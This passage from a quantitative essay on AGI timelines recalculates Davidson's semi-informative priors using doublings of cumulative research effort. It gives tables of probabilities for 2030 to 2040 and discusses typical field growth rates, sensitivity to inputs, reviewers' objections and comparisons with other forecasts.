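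A false surge in a single year of data raises the count as much as a real one would. Treating the doubling of ICML submissions in 2026 as a doubling of the workforce would give an *s* of 0.181 and, with 11% growth afterwards, 0.93 doublings by 2030 instead of 0.60, an increase of about half.

Spending shows the largest effect. Suppose research spending, adjusted for pay, grew by 11% a year until the end of 2020 and has grown by 40% a year since, as the American survey suggests for the first three of those years. Then *s* is 0.26. If spending growth slows from 40% in 2027 to 4.3% after 2030, cumulative effort measured in money doubles 1.5 times by 2030, 2.7 times by 2035 and 3.4 times by 2040. The 2040 figure is well above the 2.11 doublings in the middle case for researchers, even though yearly spending grows less than the number of researchers between 2026 and 2040. With the headcount's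 *s* of 0.104, the same spending path would give only 2.3 doublings by 2040. The higher count depends on the guess that spending kept growing by 40% a year after 2023, which also implies 1.6 doublings between 2020 and 2026 that did not lead to AGI.

### Checking the result in a spreadsheet

A spreadsheet gives the same answers without the formula and can handle growth that changes every year. It needs a starting total, but nobody has a full record of researcher numbers back to 1956. Lafond and colleagues had the same problem with products that lacked early production records. They divided output in the first recorded year by its average growth rate, which gives the total before that year if growth was steady.

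For AI, set the number of researchers at the end of 2026 to 100. Dividing by 0.1044 gives a starting total of 958. The divisor is 0.1044 instead of 0.11 because the 100 is the size of the workforce at the end of the year, not the work done during it. For each later year, take the average of the number of researchers at the start and end of the year, add it to the total, divide the new total by 958, and take the logarithm to base 2. The fast case looks like this:

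| End of year | Researchers | Work done in the year | Total so far | Doublings since 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 100 | – | 958 | 0 |
| 2027 | 120 | 110 | 1,068 | 0.16 |
| 2028 | 144 | 132 | 1,200 | 0.32 |
| 2029 | 173 | 158 | 1,359 | 0.50 |
| 2030 | 207 | 190 | 1,549 | 0.69 |

Continuing the count to 2040 gives 2.96 doublings, the same as the formula. Using the number of researchers at the end of each year instead of the average for the year gives 0.74 doublings by 2030, a small overestimate.

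The starting total must be calculated from past growth, not expected future growth. Dividing 100 by 0.1823, the *k* for 20% growth, gives a starting total of 548 and 1.05 doublings by 2030, which repeats the original mistake in another form. Lafond and colleagues warn that the estimated starting total matters most for products that have grown slowly. The starting total equals about 23 years of output at 4.3% growth, but nine years at 11%.

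Three tests catch most errors in the spreadsheet. With 11% growth throughout, it should show 0.15 new doublings every year. Multiplying the starting total and every headcount by ten should not change the number of doublings. When growth changes from one steady rate to another, the count must lie between the results for the two rates, which are 0.60 and 1.05 for the fast case in 2030.

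## Setting the chance per doubling and comparing with calendar years

To turn a count of doublings into a forecast, a forecaster needs the chance that each doubling produces AGI. They could estimate it directly from figures on how much research other ambitious technologies needed. Davidson mentions this method but uses a quicker one, converting the existing estimate of 1/300 per calendar year. The conversion requires one new number, the growth rate of an ordinary research field.

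### From a chance per year to a chance per doubling

Davidson chose 1/300 by looking at other technologies and research problems, without considering how quickly AI research was growing. Effort in those fields usually grew over time, so the estimate already allows for some growth, which the typical growth rate makes explicit. If AI research had always grown at that rate, counting effort should give the same forecast for every date as counting years.

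With a typical rate of 4.3%, the conversion goes as follows:

- Cumulative effort that grows by 4.3% a year doubles every 16.46 years.
- The calendar-year prior starts with 299 virtual failures, each lasting one year. Dividing 299 by 16.46 gives 18.2 doublings.
- The effort-based prior therefore starts with virtual failures worth 18.2 doublings.

The formula for calendar years then works for doublings as well:

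chance of AGI within the next *d* doublings = *d* / (18.2 + *f* + *d*)

Here *f* is the number of doublings since 1956 that have not produced AGI. When *f* is zero, the first doubling has a 1/19.2 chance of producing AGI, or 5.2%. Davidson gives roughly 6%. Multiplying 16.46 years by 1/300 gives 5.5%, which is slightly too high because each year without AGI lowers the chance for the next.

The formula also gives a prior probability of 50% that AGI arrives within the first 18.2 doublings, which would bring cumulative effort to about 300,000 times the small amount of AI research that existed in 1956. The first of the 1% trials has about a 1 in 1,270 chance of success.

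At 11% growth, the 70 years from the end of 1956 to the end of 2026 contain 10.5 doublings, so the formula becomes

chance of AGI within the next *d* doublings = *d* / (18.2 + 10.5 + *d*)

The chance that AGI arrives during the next doubling is 1/29.7, or 3.4%. Ten and a half doublings without AGI have lowered the chance per doubling by about a third. The field completes its next doubling in mid-2032 in the fast case, in the summer of 2033 in the middle case and around the start of 2035 in the slow case. In each case, the chance of AGI by that date is 3.4%.

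The figure of 10.5 is rough. It assumes steady growth of 11% a year to 400,000 researchers, which implies that about 270 people already worked on AI in 1956. Davidson assumed ten when converting headcounts into growth rates, and growing from ten to 400,000 takes about 15 doublings. With 15 failures instead of 10.5, the chance for the next doubling falls from 3.4% to 2.9%. But 15 is probably too many, because the 400,000 includes people who apply AI to other subjects, while the ten is a guess at a small founding group.

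### Davidson's results for 2036

Davidson calculated the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, given that 64 years of research had failed to produce it by the end of 2020. In the table, the number of researchers grows at a constant rate from 1956 to 2036.

| Forecast | First-trial probability of 1/1000 a year | 1/300 | 1/100 | 1/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.5% | 4.2% | 8.9% | 12% |
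| Effort, 3% growth | 1.1% | 3.2% | 7.3% | 11% |
| Effort, 7% growth | 2.3% | 6.0% | 11% | 14% |
| Effort, 11% growth | 3.3% | 7.9% | 13% | 16% |
| Effort, 16% growth | 4.4% | 9.7% | 15% | 17% |
| Effort, 21% growth | 5.3% | 11% | 16% | 17% |

The formula reproduces these figures to within about half a percentage point. At 7% growth, for example, the field goes through 6.25 doublings by the end of 2020 and another 1.56 by the end of 2036. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance is 1.56 / (18.2 + 6.25 + 1.56), or 6.0%.

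Davidson's central estimate, for 11% growth and a first-trial probability of 1/300, is 7.9%, nearly twice the 4.2% from calendar years. Counting effort instead of calendar years lowers the forecast only in the row for 3% growth, because that is the only growth rate in the table lower than the typical 4.3%.

### Why faster growth raises the chance

A field that grows faster than a typical one has more trials per year. From 2020 to 2036, cumulative effort doubles 0.97 times at 4.3% growth and 2.41 times at 11%, which gives the faster-growing field about 2.5 times as many trials.

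The forecast rises by less than that because the past contains more trials too, and all of them failed. The 64 years before 2021 hold 3.9 doublings at 4.3% growth and 9.6 at 11%. The two calculations are

- typical growth: 0.97 / (18.2 + 3.9 + 0.97) = 4.2%
- 11% growth: 2.41 / (18.2 + 9.6 + 2.41) = 8.0%

The small difference from the 7.9% in the table comes from rounding and method. Faster growth makes the numerator 2.5 times as large and the denominator 1.3 times as large, so the chance is 1.9 times as high. At 21% growth there are 4.5 times as many future trials as in a typical field, but the chance is only 2.6 times as high.

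Even faster growth brings the forecast closer to a limit. Once the failed doublings far outnumber the 18.2 virtual ones, the virtual ones hardly matter, and the chance approaches the share of all trials between 1956 and 2036 that fall in the last 16 years. With steady growth, that share is 16/80, or 20%. Laplace's rule also gave about 20% for 2036, because its single virtual failure has almost no effect when there are 64 real ones. Davidson notes that no first-trial probability, however high, can raise the calendar-year forecast above this level.

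No real field could grow fast enough to get near the limit. Even a 15% forecast for 2036 would require growth of about 60% a year since 1956. At that rate, a field with one researcher in 1956 would have had more than ten trillion by 2020.

The limit also explains why switching from calendar years to effort makes the most difference to forecasters who thought AGI was very hard from the start. In the table, at a first-trial probability of 1/1000, switching to effort at 11% growth more than doubles the chance. At 1/50, it raises the chance by only a third, because the calendar-year figure is already 12% and has little room to rise.

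All this assumes that growth was equally fast before and after 2020. If growth had been slower before 2020, there would have been fewer failures, which would raise the chance. There would also be fewer doublings to come, since a change in hiring takes years to affect cumulative effort, and this would lower the chance. Davidson finds that the two effects nearly cancel. A field that grows by 16% a year throughout has a 9.7% chance by 2036, and so does one that grows by 11% a year until 2020 and by 16% afterwards. The higher the first-trial probability, the more the effect of fewer failures outweighs the effect of fewer doublings.

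### Chances by 2030, 2035 and 2040

Six more years have passed without AGI, so both kinds of forecast are lower for any fixed date. For 2036, the calendar-year forecast has fallen from 4.2% to 2.6%, and the effort-based forecast, assuming 11% growth, from 7.9% to 5.0%.

The next table gives the chance of AGI by three later dates, using a first-trial probability of 1/300, a typical growth rate of 4.3% and the doublings already counted for each path.

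| Forecast from the end of 2026 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1.1% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Effort, no growth after 2026 | 1.7% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| Effort, slow case (4.3%) | 1.8% | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| Effort, 11% to 2030, then none | 2.1% | 4.0% | 5.4% |
| Effort, 11% to 2036, then 4.3% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| Effort, middle case (11%) | 2.1% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
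| Effort, fast case (20%) | 2.4% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Effort measured by spending | 4.9% | 8.3% | 10.4% |

In the middle case, cumulative effort doubles 2.11 times by 2040, so the chance of AGI by then is 2.11 / (18.2 + 10.5 + 2.11), or 6.8%. Counting calendar years instead gives 14 / (299 + 70 + 14), or 3.7%.

The middle case gives about 1.9 times the calendar-year chance at all three dates. In the fast case, the ratio rises from 2.2 in 2030 to 2.6 in 2040, as new recruits make up more of the cumulative total. In the slow case, it falls from 1.7 to 1.4.

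The slow case exceeds the calendar-year forecast even though its growth rate of 4.3% is exactly the typical one. This is because the field has been growing by 11% a year, so cumulative effort keeps growing faster than 4.3% for many years after hiring slows. The two forecasts would agree if AI research had grown by 4.3% a year since 1956. If the number of researchers stops growing at the end of 2026, the effect is weaker, but cumulative effort still grows by an average of 6.6% a year until 2040, which keeps the chance above the calendar-year figure.

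Differences in growth have a much smaller effect on the chance of AGI than on the size of the field. The fast case has seven times as many researchers as the slow one in 2040, but less than twice the chance of AGI by then. For 2030, all forecasts based on researcher numbers lie between 1.7% and 2.4%, so a better projection of hiring would do little to improve a forecast for the next four years.

A recent surge in hiring would matter more for the near term. Suppose the number of researchers grew by 20% a year from the end of 2021 to the end of 2026, as the raw count of arXiv authors suggests, and by 11% a year before and after that. The chance of AGI by 2030 then rises from 2.1% to 2.6%, and the chance by 2040 from 6.8% to 7.8%, even after counting the surge's extra doublings as failures.

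The spending row gives the highest figures. Nearly half of its 10.4% chance by 2040 comes in the first four years, when the effects of the recent boom are strongest. This row should get much less weight than the others because it depends on a guess about spending since 2023 and counts a dollar spent on computing the same as a dollar spent on pay.

Treating 20% growth in researchers as 20% growth in cumulative effort would raise the fast case's chance by 2040 from 9.3% to 11.4%.

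### When counting years gives the higher chance

Effort-based forecasts are sometimes lower than calendar-year forecasts. Davidson's results for 3% growth show the simplest case, a field that has always grown more slowly than a typical one. Its future years contain fewer trials than under the calendar-year prior, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 3.2% instead of 4.2%.

AI research has grown quickly for decades, so the effort-based prior already includes more failures per year than the calendar-year prior, which raises the dividing line above 4.3%. At the end of 2026, the calendar-year prior includes 369 years of failure, virtual and real together, and the effort-based prior includes 28.7 doublings, a ratio of 12.9 years per doubling. From then on, the effort-based forecast for a given date is higher only if cumulative effort doubles, on average, more often than once every 12.9 years, which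 means growth of more than 5.5% a year.

If hiring plateaus for long enough, cumulative effort falls below that line. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 11% a year until the end of 2030 and then stays level. The table shows the chance that AGI arrives in individual years, given that it has not arrived earlier.

| Year | Calendar years | Effort, growth stops in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.27% | 0.51% |
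| 2035 | 0.26% | 0.34% |
| 2039 | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| 2040 | 0.26% | 0.25% |

By 2039 the two yearly chances are almost equal, and from 2040 the effort-based one is lower. The total chance since 2026 is still higher by effort in 2040, at 5.4% against 3.7%, because the effort-based yearly chance was higher in the earlier years. If the plateau continued, the total based on calendar years would catch up only around 2061.

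In the slow case the order also reverses, but later, with the yearly chance falling below the calendar-year one around 2049. Growth in cumulative effort gradually settles to 4.3%. By then the field is growing at an ordinary pace, but its earlier fast growth has left it with a longer record of failure than ordinary growth would have.

The two kinds of forecast can differ greatly over very long periods if the workforce stops growing. Davidson worked out what someone in 1956 should have believed if the number of researchers were going to grow by 12.9% a year until 2100 and then stay constant. Counting effort gives a 60% chance of AGI within 150 years, compared with 33% by calendar years. At about 600 years the two forecasts agree. But the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years is 32% by effort and only 3% by calendar years, because a constant workforce adds hardly any new trials after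 a few thousand years. The figures are approximate, but they show that counting effort moves probability towards periods when the field is growing quickly, so it isn't always the more optimistic method.

### How fast a typical field grows

The advantage over calendar years depends on 4.3% being the right comparison. Davidson also tried 8.6%, near the top of the range for individual fields. A field growing at that rate doubles its cumulative effort every 8.4 years, so the same 1/300 a year spreads over about twice as many doublings, and the first doubling has a chance of 2.7% instead of 5.2%. The central estimate for 2036, seen from 2020, falls from 7.9% to 5.1%. (On the web page, the table with these results carries the label 4.3% by mistake. Its figures match 8.6%.)

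Davidson uses the average growth rate for all American research because AI research would have grown at that rate if it had kept a constant share of the national total. He admits that fields differ so much that any choice is somewhat arbitrary.

The spending data behind that average cover software, books, music and films as well as research and development, according to the working-paper version of the study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017). Research and development makes up most of the spending, but growth in the other items also affects the average.

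A more serious objection is that growth in the total number of researchers is a poor guide to growth in a typical field, because large fields dominate the total. Davidson gives the example of a few big fields growing by 1% a year and many small ones growing by 8%. If the small fields together employ a little under half of all researchers, the total grows by 4.3% a year, but a field picked at random is probably a small one growing by 8%. AI was a very small field in 1956, so the small fields may be the fairer comparison.

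Bloom and colleagues measured growth in several individual areas, and most of their figures are above 4.3%:

| Area of research | Growth in research effort per year |
|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | about 7% |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 6.0% |
| Better seeds for four crops, 1969–2009 | 4.5% to 7.9% |
| The same crops, including crop protection | 1.3% to 5.0% |
| Cancer and heart disease, all publications | 3.6% to 5.7% |
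| Cancer and heart disease, clinical trials only | 7.1% to 9.0% |
| Research within American companies since 1980 | 2.4% to 8.8% |

The growth rate rises as the definition gets narrower. Research on better maize seed grew by 7.8% a year, but only by 4.2% when work on pesticides and other crop protection is included. For cancer, publications grew by 4.0% a year and publications on clinical trials by 8.5%. The 11% figure covers everyone who publishes on AI, so a forecaster should compare it with the broader definitions, which favours a typical rate of about 4% to 6%.

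These areas are also not a random sample. Computer chips and maize are famous successes, and successful fields attract money. The company figures have a similar bias, because the main sample left out decades in which a company's sales fell. When Bloom and colleagues included companies with weak or falling sales, their estimate of average growth in research effort over three decades was 4.1% instead of 6.7%. Including fields that stagnated or disappeared would probably lower the average across fields too.

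Publication records go back further and cover more subjects. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020) found that publications grew by 5.1% a year in the life sciences and 5.5% in the physical and technical sciences. Both are very large groups of fields, so these rates don't resolve the objection about size. They do suggest that 4.3% is somewhat low even for research in the broadest sense, although the numbers of papers and researchers may grow at different rates.

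*How do scientific disciplines evolve in applied sciences?* (2019) provides some direct evidence that young fields grow faster. Among the fields it compared within experimental physics, newer ones had higher growth rates. Even the older examples grew faster than 4.3% a year. Research on polarization, which began in 1859, grew by roughly 7% a year, and atomic physics, which began in 1917, by roughly 9%.

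However, fast early growth doesn't usually last. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) examined 1.5 million arXiv papers in 175 fields and found that the fields consistently had a rapid rise and then a longer decline. Many of these fields are narrow topics that researchers leave for the next one, so AI as a whole may not follow the same pattern. But because AI is 70 years old, the pattern is a reason not to compare its growth with that of other fields in their first decade or two.

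Davidson says the typical growth rate should ideally reflect the fields behind the estimate of 1/300. That estimate corresponds to a 25% chance of success within 100 years, so the relevant rate is an average over about a century. A field that starts with ten researchers has about 670 after 100 years if it grows at 4.3% a year, and about 38,000 if it grows at 8.6%. The first number looks small for a field trying to build a world-changing technology, and the second is large but quite possible. However, some of the historical developments that Davidson used took place when research grew much more slowly, which supports a lower rate.

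The evidence as a whole supports a typical rate somewhat above 4.3%, perhaps around 6%, though nobody has collected the figures that would settle it. The next table shows how the chance of AGI by 2040 depends on the rate chosen. The calendar-year figure is 3.7% in every row.

| Typical growth rate | Chance for the first doubling | Slow case | Middle case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 9.3% |
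| 6% | 3.8% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 7.7% |
| 8.6% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 2.2% | 2.8% | 3.7% | 5.1% |

If a typical field grows by 6% a year, the middle case gives about one and a half times the calendar-year chance instead of nearly twice. At 8.6%, the middle case is only a fifth higher than the calendar-year figure, and the slow case falls below it. At 11%, the middle case matches the calendar-year forecast exactly, because AI research would be growing at the same rate as a typical field.

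A forecaster who replaces 1/300 with another estimate must also choose a typical rate. Suppose someone arrives at 1/100 by studying only fast-growing fields such as computer chips. Their estimate already includes the benefit of rapid growth, so converting it at 4.3% would count that benefit twice. Davidson tried to avoid this when choosing 1/300, and advises anyone who has not to give the calendar-year forecast more weight.

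## Testing the result with other inputs and other evidence

In the middle case, AGI has a 6.8% chance of arriving by 2040. Better counts of researchers would make that figure a little more reliable, but it also depends on the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes and the start date, which nobody can find by counting. The figure also leaves out everything people have learned from AI systems themselves.

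### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the table changes one input and keeps the others at their central values, which are a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, a start in 1956, typical growth of 4.3% and 11% growth in AI researchers. The third column shows Davidson's forecasts for 2036, made from the end of 2020. The last column shows how similar changes affect a forecast for 2040 made from the end of 2026.

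| Input | Range | Chance by 2036, from 2020 | Chance by 2040, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | 1/1000 to 1/100 | 3.3% to 13% | 2.9% to 11.3% |
| Growth in AI researchers | 7% to 16% throughout; for 2040, 4.3% to 20% after 2026 | 6.0% to 9.7% | 5.2% to 9.3% |
| Typical growth rate | 8.6% to 4.3% | 5.1% to 7.9% | 4.4% to 6.8% |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 to 1 | 5.8% to 7.9% | 5.0% to 6.8% |
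| Start date | 1956 to 2000 | 7.9% to 10% | 6.8% to 8.7% |

The first-trial probability matters most. Moving it from one end of its range to the other multiplies the chance of AGI by about four, while doing the same with the growth rate changes the chance by less than a factor of two. Growth would have mattered almost as much if it could lie anywhere between the 3% and 21% in Davidson's sources, but newer data make both ends unlikely. Nobody has comparable data for the first-trial probability. Davidson suggests listing goals that were as central to other scientific fields as AGI is to AI, and checking how often those fields achieved them.

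The number of virtual successes has a smaller effect. With the first-trial probability unchanged, halving the virtual successes also halves the virtual failures, from 18.2 doublings to 9.1. The 10.5 real doublings without AGI then outweigh the virtual ones and lower the chance further. For *v* virtual successes and *f* failed doublings, the chance of AGI within the next *d* doublings is

1 − [(18.2*v* + *f*) / (18.2*v* + *f* + *d*)]^*v*

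Setting *v* = 1 gives the formula used so far. The same change matters less when counting calendar years, because that count includes fewer failures than the effort-based one. In that case, it lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%.

Even this may exaggerate the effect of halving the virtual successes. A forecaster might have chosen the first-trial probability to match an estimate of how likely AGI was in the first century of research. To keep that estimate the same with half as many virtual successes, the forecaster would have to raise the first-trial probability. In Davidson's calendar-year figures, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives an 8.9% chance of AGI by 2036 with one virtual success and 6.4% with half of one. Raising the first-trial probability to 1/50 to compensate increases the 6.4% to 8.0%.

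A start date of 2000 removes the failures before that year but still counts the earlier research in cumulative effort. This raises estimates based on optimistic priors the most, because the failures had lowered them the most. Davidson's high estimate, with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 16% growth, rises from 15% to 25%. The year 2000 was chosen because that is roughly when a computer with about the processing power of a human brain could first be bought for a billion dollars. That is a reason to think earlier failures uninformative, but it relies on a comparison between computers and brains, which the exercise was supposed to exclude.

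An earlier start date lowers the forecast. People have tried to automate their work since ancient times, and if every year since 5000 BC counted as one trial, the calendar-year chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 4.2% to 0.22%. But a year in the Bronze Age brought far less technical progress than a year in the twentieth century. Davidson tried weighting years by world population, by economic growth and by growth in French output per person. With these weightings, the nearly seven thousand years before 1956 count as 139 to 220 trials, and the chance falls only to about 3%. An earlier start would hardly affect an effort-based prior, because there were no AI researchers before 1940.

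Davidson gives some weight to both a late start and half a virtual success, and treats their effects as cancelling out. Applying both at once gives a 7.2% chance of AGI by 2040, close to the original 6.8%.

### Averaging over rival priors

A forecaster who cannot choose between two priors can average them, but the weights have to change as failures accumulate. Davidson explains why with a button that either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one. Someone who considers the two equally likely, and doesn't change their mind after silent presses, gives every press a 25% chance of making a sound. The chance of three silent presses is then 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. But they also believe there is a 50% chance that the button never works, so the chance of three silent presses must be at least 50%. To avoid this contradiction, they have to become more confident after each silent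 press that the button never works.

Seventy years without AGI are evidence about how much weight each prior deserves. In 1956, the calendar-year prior gave an 82% chance that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2020, and the effort-based prior with 11% growth gave 65%. Someone who began with equal confidence in both should multiply each weight by these figures and rescale the results to total 100%. This gives the calendar-year prior a weight of 56% and the effort-based prior 44%. The combined chance of AGI by 2036 is then 5.9%, compared with 6.1% with equal weights.

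Six more years hardly change the weights, which are still 56% and 44% at the end of 2026. The combined chance is then 1.5% by 2030 and 5.1% by 2040. The failures so far favour calendar years only slightly, so they don't show which way of counting is right.

The years without AGI count more heavily against very optimistic priors. Davidson averaged calendar-year priors with first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. If they start with equal weights, the most optimistic has only 7% of the weight by 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% from a plain average. For priors based on research effort, with 11% annual growth, equal starting weights on 1/1000, 1/300 and 1/100 become 46%, 34% and 20% by the end of 2026. The chance of AGI by 2040 is then 5.9%, a little below the 6.8% from 1/300 alone.

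The same method can include the possibility that AGI is impossible, which becomes more likely with every failure to build it. If that possibility had a 20% chance in 1956, it has a 28% chance now, and the chance of AGI by 2040 is 4.9% instead of 6.8%. Davidson's main estimate uses 10% rather than 20%, partly because humans already show that general intelligence can exist.

The main estimate, about 8% by 2036, is an average of this kind. Its initial weights are 30% each on calendar years, researcher effort and computing power, and 10% on AGI being impossible. It is close to the 7.9% from researcher effort alone only by coincidence.

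### Other definitions of a trial

Assuming equal chances per doubling of effort is a judgement, and other ways of counting effort give different forecasts. The most obvious alternative gives every researcher-year the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which Davidson rejected for implying too much certainty. In a field growing by 11% a year, the chance that AGI has been produced would then rise from 25% to 75% in 21 years, because cumulative effort has to grow only ninefold. With equal chances per doubling, the same rise takes about 320 years. A different first-trial probability would move the 21-year period but not lengthen it.

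The definition also implies, oddly, that if the field kept growing at 11% a year, the chance of success would settle at about 10% a year and stay there even after a thousand years of failure.

Counting researcher-years equally does not always make AGI look closer. The result for 2040 depends on where the forecaster places the 21 years. The chance of AGI by 2040 is 4.5% under a prior that gives AGI a 25% chance in the first century of research, and 10% under one that gives it a 45% chance, as the ordinary effort-based prior does at 11% growth.

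A forecaster may instead believe that AGI is very likely to arrive before effort reaches some limit. Suppose they had been 90% sure in 1956 that AGI would take no more than 20 doublings of effort, with each of the 20 equally likely to produce it. After 10.5 doublings without AGI, most of the remaining probability falls in the next 9.5, and the chance of AGI by 2040 is 18%. Davidson's prior cannot represent this belief, because its chance per doubling always falls after a failure. He recommends a different distribution for anyone with good grounds for a limit, but the history of researcher numbers provides no such grounds.

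Davidson also tried treating each 1% increase in the computing used for the largest training run as a trial. To set the chance of success per trial, he used an OpenAI study of an image-recognition test. Over seven years, better algorithms had reduced the computing needed for a given score 44-fold, equivalent to 5.5 doublings of computing. Cumulative research effort had doubled about once in that time, so he treated one doubling of effort as equivalent to about five doublings of computing. This gives a 7% chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run costs $100 million by then, and 13% if it costs $100 billion. Averaging these figures with others based on the computing done by brains and by evolution raises the estimate to 15%. Davidson calls the biological comparisons highly speculative, and they use the kind of evidence that the prior was meant to exclude.

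Counting the work of AI systems as research effort could raise the number of doublings much further. Suppose AI systems start doing as much research as people at the end of 2026, and both amounts then grow by 11% a year. Cumulative effort doubles 1.03 times by 2030 instead of 0.60 times, which raises the chance of AGI by then from 2.1% to 3.5%. If the work of AI systems doubles every year instead, cumulative effort doubles 1.9 times by 2030 and 11.3 times by 2040, and the chance of AGI reaches 6.3% by 2030 and 28% by 2040. Both cases are illustrations, since nobody has measured how many researcher-years AI systems replace. In the second case, AI systems would also have to do more than 16,000 times as much research in 2040 as in 2026, and a shortage of computers for experiments could make most of that work useless. Still, a forecaster who expects AI to take over research should not rely on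 the human headcount, because the choice between 11% and 20% growth in researchers would matter far less than the growth in AI's work.

### Objections from reviewers and readers

Davidson published three academic reviews of the report, with replies. The reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser discusses at length the objection that AI research is not a series of trials with a constant chance of success. A reader of Epoch AI's guide made the same objection more bluntly with the example of the light bulb. The reader argued that no number of inventors could have made one in ancient Greece, but that by the late nineteenth century the materials and theory were ready and success was almost inevitable. Another reader answered that Edison found a good filament by trying thousands of materials, much like drawing lottery tickets. The first reader replied that Edison's search covered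 only the last few years of a much longer effort.

Davidson has three answers. A forecaster can start counting later, for instance in 1966, if AGI was out of reach in the first decade. They can use the variant in which AGI requires several separate achievements. Or they can set trials aside and judge whether the resulting probability distribution over dates is reasonable. Davidson expects other reasonable distributions to change the result by less than a factor of two, but admits that the argument for this is not conclusive and lists a dozen distributions that still need testing.

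The light-bulb story is persuasive partly because readers know when the light bulb was invented. An inventor in 1800 could not tell whether success was 10 years away or 200, and the prior describes that kind of ignorance. The objection is stronger against someone who knows roughly what is missing and uses the prior anyway. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, another reviewer, pointed out that if AGI needs three breakthroughs, the inputs have to change after each one. By Davidson's figures, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 20% chance by 2036 if one achievement was missing in 2020, but only 0.8% if three independent ones were.

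The reader who brought up the light bulb also doubted that a "first trial" means anything, since AI research had no clear first attempt. The calculation doesn't depend on one, because the size of a trial is chosen for convenience. Davidson's calculations use steps of 0.01% instead of 1%.

Halpern mainly criticized the report's use of a single probability. A 50% chance of heads can describe a coin known to be fair or a coin nobody has examined, and a decision-maker may want to treat them differently. Halpern would keep a set of weighted priors and choose the action that minimizes regret. He also worried about unforeseen factors, and said that a government hostile to AI research, for example, could change the chances. Still, he considered the report the most serious attempt at the question he had seen, and its estimate as reasonable as any other single number.

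In reply, Davidson agreed that the forecast probably misses unknown factors and gave an example in which the best action can depend on the decision rule. Suppose investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Four of five equally weighted priors imply that AGI is far away, and the fifth implies that it is near. Investing is then worth 0.6 on average, compared with 1 for not investing, so someone who maximises the average does not invest. But not investing loses 2 if AGI is near, while investing loses only 1 if it is far away, so someone who wants to limit the worst regret invests. Davidson used a single probability for simplicity and left the comparison of actions to later work. A low probability of AGI by 2030 is therefore not by itself a reason to do nothing.

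In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson complained about the presentation, contrasting an ideal mathematical paper, whose introduction makes all the assumptions clear, with papers whose readers have to search for them. The version Davidson published the following March has a table of the main inputs in its opening summary and an online tool for changing them. But some assumptions remain in footnotes, including that a little AI research took place before 1956.

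Reviewers also found the numbers too precise. Davidson agrees that anything beyond one significant figure is meaningless, so 6.8% by 2040 should be read as about 7%. The decimals are useful only for comparing calculations.

A further worry is that the method would also assign a sizeable probability to absurd events, such as the discovery of the philosopher's stone. Davidson replies that the inputs for the stone would be very different. No serious field of science is looking for it, people have failed to find it for centuries, and it is much more likely than AGI to be impossible. A better answer would be to test the method on the past. Davidson suggests applying it to technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century, and checking whether the predicted share of them arrived.

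### What other methods forecast

In 2021, Davidson suggested lowering the prior for the next few years because AI could not run a company, write a novel or do scientific research, and seemed unlikely to learn all this in that time. Assuming that AGI would not arrive before the end of 2025 lowered the main estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. Those years have passed, and the argument is now much weaker because agents such as OpenAI's already do part of the research themselves.

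Forecasters who use such evidence give far higher probabilities than the prior. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. All the update's authors think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The middle case of the effort-based prior gives AGI a 0.5% chance of arriving in 2027.

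*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives later dates. Its milestone is AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in 2047. The institute collected these answers in April and May, before OpenAI released Astra.

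The three milestones set different standards. Replacing the best AI researchers requires less than AGI, because those researchers do only one kind of work. Outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks is close to Davidson's definition of AGI. The institute's milestone requires AI to meet a standard in every occupation, but that standard is lower than the performance of the best human. Davidson's prior is too crude to reflect these differences, because nobody could say whether the first-trial probability should be 1/300 for one milestone and 1/250 for another.

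The institute's dates are also easy to misread because they assume that the milestone arrives this century. The effort-based prior gives a very similar date under the same assumption. If researcher numbers grow by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4.3% after that, the chance of AGI by 2100 is 19%, and half of that chance falls before the end of 2049. Even the calendar-year prior gives a median of about 2060 if AGI is assumed to arrive this century. A median date of 2050 is therefore compatible with either a high or a low chance of AGI this century, so it does not show how far the panel disagrees with the prior.

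Other methods fall between the two groups. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that prediction markets and models based on computing power have central estimates in the 2030s. In the latest large survey of AI researchers they cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than the median from a survey taken a year before. The same survey's median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some of that gap reflects the time needed to put AI to use, but changing the wording for a single milestone can also move answers by 10 to 15 years.

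Sarma and colleagues find that estimates from several methods have moved earlier, but that the field has no resolved forecasts to check any method against. People with similar training who look at the same data still disagree widely. Agreement between methods is some evidence for earlier dates, but it is weaker than it looks because surveyed researchers, market traders and modellers all watch the same AI systems.

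### How strong the other evidence has to be

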